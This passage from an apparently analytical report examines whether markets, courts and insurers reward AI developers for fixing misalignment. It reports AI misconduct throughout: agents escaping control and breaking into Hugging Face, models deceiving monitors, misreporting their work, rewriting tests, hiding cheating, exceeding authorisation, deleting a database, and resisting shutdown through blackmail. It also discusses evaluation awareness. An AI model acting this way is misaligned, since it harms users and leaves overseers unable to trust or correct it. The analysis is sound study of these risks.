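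The famous cases probably cost more than a typical failure, but they mostly involve fast-growing developers that could absorb the loss. A small deployer might not be able to. In Kore.ai's survey, 28 per cent of companies running agents had lost customers after an agent failed, and presumably few of those failures made the news.

| Case | Worst harm | Was anything hidden? | Main documented cost | Who imposed it |
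|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Bad personal advice | OpenAI had not announced the update | Withdrawal after three days | OpenAI, after complaints |
| Cursor's invented policy | Confused customers | The bot had a human name | Some cancellations | Customers |
| Replit's deleted database | Temporary loss of data | The agent wrongly ruled out recovery | A refund and new safeguards | Replit, after a complaint |
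| Grok's posts | Praise of Hitler | No | A delayed government deal | The GSA |
| Grok's images | Sexualised images of real people | No | Temporary bans | Foreign governments |
| Cruise's accident | Serious injury | Yes, the dragging | Permits, then the whole business | California, then General Motors |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None that Anthropic knew of | No | 19 days without Fable | US government |

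Concealment seems to matter most when a company hides something from an authority that can stop it operating. Cruise did this and lost its permits, while Cursor and Replit corrected their systems' false statements quickly and kept growing. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices fall less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

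However, these cases show only the penalty for getting caught, because companies that hid a fault successfully are missing from the sample. If hiding a fault saves a company $10 million and exposure would cost it $50 million, hiding it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent.

How much an incident's severity affects the company's losses depends on who is harmed. Cruise's accident did the most serious harm to a single victim and led to the largest loss. But Grok's images harmed far more people than Replit's agent did, and xAI's value still rose. Most of the people in the photographs were not paying xAI, so they could not respond by cancelling a purchase or subscription.

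Companies' warnings to investors follow the same pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' official filings. The filings had covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies must disclose risks that matter to their investors, so their lawyers evidently expect few social harms to become expensive.

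Publicity affected how quickly companies responded more than how much money they lost. Cursor corrected its bot within hours, Replit began repairs over a weekend and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. These quick responses support claim 3 for publicly visible faults. Grok's posts were notorious around the world, but their clearest commercial cost was one delayed deal.

The evidence that penalties grow with capability comes mainly from governments. The US order covered only Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the AI Kill Switch Act is also aimed at the most powerful models. Customers showed no such pattern. A support chatbot's mistake drove some of Cursor's customers away, while OpenAI reported faster growth in the months after its most advanced agents had broken into another company. This comparison is an imperfect test of whether customers tolerate less from more capable AI, because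 Cursor's customers thought they had lost something they were paying for, while OpenAI's customers had lost nothing.

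## Courts, product law and insurers

Courts can make a company pay for harm even when it loses no customers over it, which gives the company a reason to protect outsiders as well as buyers. The strength of that reason depends on what victims have to prove and who ultimately pays.

### Carelessness and defects

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs B and would have prevented expected harm of P × L, the probability of the loss times its size, when

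B < P × L.

Suppose a chatbot causes $10 million of harm a year, and a $2 million filter would prevent $3 million of that harm. The developer is careless if it skips the filter. If it installs the filter and no other precaution is worth its cost, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining $7 million.

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. Under strict liability, the seller must pay even if it was careful. A developer that owed the remaining $7 million would have a reason to look for precautions that no court yet expects, including new alignment research.

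In practice the two kinds of claim overlap. Florida makes both against OpenAI in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). Its negligence claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, such as inadequate safety testing. Its claim of defective design concerns ChatGPT itself, and the state offers three reasons for calling it defective:

1. ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
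2. Its dangers outweigh its benefits.
3. OpenAI could have used a feasible alternative design that did less harm.

The second and third reasons involve much the same weighing of costs and benefits as negligence. But under the first, a developer could test as thoroughly as anyone in the industry and still lose.

This difference matters most for hidden misalignment. If a model behaves well in every known test and later deceives its users, the developer can argue that it took all reasonable care, even though the users received a product less safe than they expected.

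### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada lost a case over an unintentional error by its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's statement that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

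Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay.

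The ruling against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared company might have done better. The airline relied partly on its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal the relevant terms.

The sum is large compared with what a chatbot saves per answer. If each correct answer saves an airline $5 and each wrong one costs it $812, the airline breaks even when about 0.6 per cent of answers are wrong. But if only one misled customer in 20 gets any money, the average cost of a wrong answer falls to about $41 and the break-even rate rises to about 11 per cent. Moffatt won 15 months after first asking for the refund, and most people would probably have given up before then.

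### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law applies only to products, and chatbot companies have argued that they provide a service. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and that the app's design caused his death.

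In May 2025, a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) proceed. She held that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, imitated human mannerisms, and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

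She also held that the companies had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. They argued that the right to free speech protected the chatbots' output, but she was not prepared at that stage to call the output speech.

Most of the design choices Garcia objected to were deliberate, so the case is more about unsafe design than about a system that departed from its developer's intentions. The judge's distinction could make some misalignment claims difficult. A user harmed by a chatbot's lie might have to show that an avoidable design choice led to it, since the lie itself is only words. The owner of a database that an agent deleted should avoid that objection more easily.

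The judge ruled before trial and so had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury ever tested them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so other developers cannot tell what similar harm would cost them.

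Plaintiffs' early victories may not last. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such rulings might give plaintiffs false hope. He also considers the opposite possibility, that lawsuits will destroy the AI industry.

### Families against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to make users psychologically dependent. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

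In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If courts accept the misuse argument, a developer could shift some of the cost of a dangerous product onto users by writing stricter terms.

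Another case tests whether a developer must pay for harm to someone who was not its customer. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Both estates sued. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state-court suit by Adams's estate was not reason enough to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. He did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame. If Adams's estate wins, OpenAI will have to pay for a kind of harm that a satisfied user would not complain about.

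### The states' suits

Eleven US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026.

| Who sued | Main allegations | What they want, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | OpenAI hid serious risks and sold a defective product | Damages, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, 14 October | OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children | Penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT |
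| California, 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Changes to its practices, its profits from them, and $2,500 per violation |
| Oregon, November | ChatGPT tells users what they want to hear, and OpenAI misled the public about its safety | At least $2 billion |

No court had ruled on whether these allegations were true when the states made them. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits' main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, so they mix misalignment with ordinary error. The states also allege that sycophancy was a deliberate way to keep people using the product. If that is true, OpenAI had a commercial reason for behaviour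 that harmed its users.

In *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, McLaughlin (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards. The company said that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

A company can reduce its risk from suits over deceptive claims by making its product safer or by promising less. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes. A sentence of small print would have addressed part of that complaint without making ChatGPT more reliable.

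Some of the October suits address misalignment in the narrow sense. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas wants the court to stop tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports another demand, to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

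California's suit against OpenAI is almost entirely about misalignment. The state alleges that OpenAI developed models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it took misalignment seriously and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

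Product liability law is a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them to anyone. California is instead suing under its law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company far more than any fine.

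The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". OpenAI also said it showed that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls. Whatever a court decides about the July attack, a developer whose agents escape in future will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected it. Courts may therefore demand more care as systems grow more capable, even if customers don't.

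These suits could become expensive without reaching a verdict. In August 2026 the Kansas Attorney General (2026) announced a $17.1 billion settlement between a group of states and Meta, the social media company. Investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. The Meta settlement is about 2 per cent of that figure, and Oregon's $2 billion is about 0.2 per cent.

### Europe's new product law

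American claimants still have to argue state by state that a chatbot is a product. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal law that would define chatbots as products. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) already defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

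A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive's preamble comes close to a rule about misalignment, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

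The directive also helps claimants prove their case, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

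One limit on the directive as a remedy for misaligned AI is its defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member states can restrict this defence, but where it applies, a developer might use it for a model that concealed its behaviour from every known test. It is unclear how courts will reconcile this use of the defence with the directive's preamble.

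The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, or damage to property or data used only for work. Neither the company whose agent rewrote its billing tests nor the customers it overcharged could use the directive. They would have to claim under contract, negligence or some other law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

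Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, consumers there generally cannot enforce the new rules directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

### What insurers will cover

Businesses insure themselves against many lawsuits, which can raise the failure rate they can tolerate. In the contract example, a missing clause costs the buyer $50,000, and the buyer can tolerate failures on 1 per cent of contracts. If an insurer paid 90 per cent of each loss and did not raise its price after claims, the buyer could tolerate failures on about 9 per cent. If the insurer stopped covering AI, the tolerable rate would fall back to 1 per cent.

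Some insurers have taken steps to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which many businesses hold against claims for injury and damage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI. One of Berkley's exclusions would cover "any actual or alleged use" of the technology. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

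Broad exclusions don't by themselves reward alignment, because they treat all AI alike. A company that chose the best-behaved agent on the market would lose its cover along with a company that chose the worst. Supporters of the business case can still take the exclusions as a sign that insurers think AI is too unpredictable.

Specialist insurers come closer to doing so. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system first and pays if performance later falls well below that level, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 per cent. This insures against unreliability, but it would not pay out for an agent that had always cheated in ways the first assessment missed, because the agent's performance would not have fallen.

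The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, links its insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard requires outside testing and covers data leaks, harmful output, hallucinations and unauthorised actions, so it addresses some forms of misalignment. An insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has more reason to test carefully than an auditor who only collects a fee. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

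### When every customer fails at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover for their AI agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing the full amount each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million will cover all the claims in more than 499 years out of 500.

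Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the danger is a faulty update that makes every agent fail together. Each company's risk is still 1 per cent and the insurer's average annual payment is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

If keeping money in reserve costs the insurer 8 per cent a year, it has to charge each company about $11,600 when failures are independent and $90,000 when they happen together. Few companies would pay $90,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000. Spreading the customers evenly across five unrelated models would cut the reserve to about $200 million and the price to $26,000. But businesses mostly buy from a handful of developers, and models trained in similar ways may share faults.

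An executive at the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times, saying that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. Anthropic has also warned investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover its risks.

Misalignment is probably harder to insure than ordinary error. Ordinary errors often depend on the details of each customer's task, so they tend to happen at different times. A tendency to deceive or exceed permissions is part of the model that every customer uses, so it can cause losses for many of them at once.

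### Developer or deployer

An injured person cannot sue an AI system, because the law treats it as property. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an agent's independence can also shield the people who build and use it from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. They propose that courts divide the blame among developer, deployer and user by examining how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had.

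Contracts often determine whether an AI company or its business customer bears a loss. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms limited liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

Such a cap matters most for the worst failures. Suppose the company with the billing software pays $40,000 a year for its agent. If it can prove that the developer is responsible, it could recover up to 80 per cent of a $50,000 loss from rewritten tests, but at most 2 per cent if the agent destroys a database worth $2 million. As customers give agents more valuable work, the developer's share of a possible loss shrinks unless its fees or the cap rise as quickly. In Tsoy's model, moving liability between the two companies mostly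 changed the fee, but deployers in that model could remove faults themselves through training. A deployer that can't do so depends on the developer to fix them, and the cap leaves the developer with little of a large loss.

Business buyers worried that copyright owners would sue them over AI-generated text and images. By early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to defend paying business customers against such claims, subject to conditions. This is good evidence that buyers can make developers take on a risk that buyers understand. The developers' standard terms contained no similar promise to pay when an agent deceives its user or exceeds its permissions. A developer confident in its model's alignment could win customers by offering that promise.

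Contract terms between companies do not bind outsiders. Under the European directive, an injured consumer can sue the maker of the finished product and, if a faulty AI model made that product defective, the model's developer too. Neither can use a contract to escape liability to the victim. The right to sue the developer matters when the deployer is small. If a travel agency with $100,000 and no insurance for AI owes an injured customer $2 million, the agency can pay only 5 per cent, and the customer has to seek the rest from the developer.

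## Faults that customers cannot see: developers' filings, release decisions and outside reviews

Customers, courts and insurers can respond only to faults that somebody has noticed. Developers are most likely to notice misalignment, because they run the tests and can read what a model writes while it works. The best evidence on whether commercial pressure leads developers to address misalignment that customers cannot see therefore comes from what developers tell investors, which models they hold back and what they let outsiders inspect.

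### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and devoted nearly a third of it to risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that misaligned behaviour could have more severe consequences as models gain autonomy, and that a model might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running. It also said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe.

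*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is the most important warning for the business case, because if the developer can't tell how aligned its models are, a customer comparing two of them is unlikely to know which is better and worth paying more for.

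Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company also warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors, and that flaws passed on this way could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic could not learn of such a flaw from its sales until a later model was on the market, and perhaps not even then.

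### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its own S-1 before its shares began trading in June. It told investors that it had designed Grok's "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice to be less restrained than the standard product. It warned that these modes carried a higher risk of explicit or misleading content, images made without people's consent, and a backlash from users or advertisers. But it also said that laws forcing it to restrict such modes could leave it with fewer customers, so it evidently thought that weaker limits could attract business too.

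These are mostly risks of misuse and deliberate design, not misalignment, and the harm tends to become known because victims find the images. Governments impose many of the costs SpaceX described. The company was under investigation in several countries and said it had already lost access to some markets.

An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), says SpaceX has reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses. SpaceX's AI division spent $7.7 billion on capital investments in the first three months of 2026, so $500 million equals about six days of that spending.

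### How much a legal warning proves

The Jerusalem Post notes that US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a danger that later occurs, but they have little reason to sue over an unnecessary warning. Lawyers therefore list remote dangers alongside likely ones. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted by CBS News, says that long lists of risks are common.

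A warning on its own is therefore weak evidence of how likely a danger is. SpaceX even told investors not to read its mentions of past events as a sign of how likely they were to happen again. Admissions of things that have already happened, such as SpaceX's loss of markets or Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at concealment, are better evidence. Money set aside for a loss is better still, because US accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss only when it considers the loss probable and can estimate it.

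Filings can also understate a danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's did, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. But a company may gain from exaggerating the danger, since a warning that its product could overpower humanity also implies that the product is very capable.

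Investors read the warnings and still valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, but they could have done so even if they thought the danger was large. Mowshowitz points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. The same is true of shares in a supermarket, so investors have no financial reason to avoid the company that might cause the disaster, though a scandal or a lawsuit can still lower its share price.

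### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded what users had authorised without asking them. This is misalignment in the narrow sense. Customers would have noticed some of the unauthorised actions, but false reports are harder to catch, as when the coding agent rewrites a test and says it has fixed the bug.

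Commercial pressure may have contributed to the fault. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles, but such an agent may also ignore limits. Jain said it was difficult to strike the right balance. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

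The timing of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 helps in judging its motives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models after more agents exceed their instructions |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
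| 29 September | AI executives meet President Trump, and OpenAI holds its developer conference |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 18 November | OpenAI explains its new safety requirements |

OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product. After the GPT-4o episode, it had also promised to block launches over such behaviour. Waiting did limited harm to its business, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new model. Still, a company thinking only of publicity would probably not have cancelled a model the day before its developer conference.

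The legal motive is plausible too, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. Florida was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, and releasing a model that had done worse in the company's own tests would have helped any later plaintiff show that OpenAI knew of the danger.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision amid calls for AI companies to answer for how people could abuse their models. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's request in June to limit GPT-5.6 had involved approving access customer by customer.

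OpenAI says its motive was safety. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It says these requirements slow releases and presents them as part of its response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published this two days after California sued it over its testing, so it had an obvious interest in describing that testing favourably.

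The earlier pauses are better evidence of concern about safety than anything OpenAI wrote. The August pause affected models that customers had not yet used, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, so no customer could have complained about them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI had also seen early signs that one of these models might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability.

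David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the beginning of October and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson had been the main author of the safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI kept selling after it shelved GPT-6.1. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but that result doesn't show that the previous version was safe.

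Commercial, legal, political and safety motives all favoured shelving GPT-6.1, and the Hugging Face incident strengthened all four, so the decision does not show which mattered most. It would be more informative if a developer withdrew a popular model after finding a hidden fault in it, without facing a lawsuit or public incident.

### What caution costs

OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. It wants shared safety standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

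This is evidence against claim 3. If customers fully rewarded precautions, a careful company would not need its rivals to take them too. But OpenAI may be exaggerating the cost, since it would benefit from rules that slowed its competitors. Customers may also value caution, but not enough to accept an older model.

Anthropic takes a similar view. Mowshowitz finds in its S-1 filing that the company will not slow development on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. It delayed some training of new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

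Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic has nevertheless made large commercial sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his list of them. Amodei says that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, giving up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate research, and competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists.

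These are real costs, but the delay and the filters were meant to prevent misuse. They show that Anthropic will give up sales to protect outsiders from its customers, not that customers reward it for removing hidden misalignment. The filters appear to have lost it some business.

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin's own list included a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents involving unauthorised access mainly on a misconfiguration, not on misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Developers have a commercial reason to describe misalignment as a technical mishap when they can, and few customers could contradict them.

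### What METR could and could not confirm

Outside reviewers can look for faults on customers' behalf. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour generally. It based this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

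Anthropic thought that each of these alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are much more reassuring if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1 per cent (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If one cause, such as the model's ability to recognise tests, defeats all four, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

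METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic had aligned them well or could contain them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

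A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever it is trying to do, but this protection weakens as models improve. Buyers cannot tell whether a model lacks the ability to do serious harm or only the inclination, because its record may be equally clean in either case. METR had also relied partly on limited capability a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Models were far more capable by the second review, but its reassurance still rested on what they couldn't do.

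The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they kept all their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a customer who read the whole public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

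In November, after getting much more access, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's accompanying report on the speed-up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is about safety, but the first is a case of commercial pressure making a developer harder to inspect.

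Anthropic had agreed by mid-October to give METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, nearly 900 for each of the six. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement. He argued that models going rogue are a business risk, so any company that hopes to last should want such oversight.

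### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens the evidence from tests because the model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reported that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

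Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* independent runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.3 per cent, which would satisfy the buyer who could tolerate failures on 1 per cent of contracts. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and only the other 40 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, the limit rises to 7.5 per cent. Those 40 may also be unusual tasks, which would make the estimate even less reliable.

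That calculation takes the most pessimistic view of the 960. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, in which case all 1,000 runs count. The suspicion matters if it changes the model's behaviour and the model is less suspicious when working for customers. A model that behaved well only because it always suspected a test would give customers no trouble until something convinced it that a task was real.

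### Why markets might reward seeming aligned

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

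Christiano's argument is about training, but people who doubt the business case can extend it to markets. A customer who renews a subscription is also grading the model, usually with less time and expertise than the developer's graders. Developers may then train the next version on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o episode.

Suppose a coding agent cheats in 100 of every 10,000 jobs, and customers notice 80 of these cases. One developer finds a fix that reduces cheating overall. Another trains its agent only against the cases that customers report, and the agent learns to hide some of its cheating instead of stopping.

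| Cases per 10,000 jobs | Before | General fix | Narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that customers notice | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Cheating that customers miss | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 50 |

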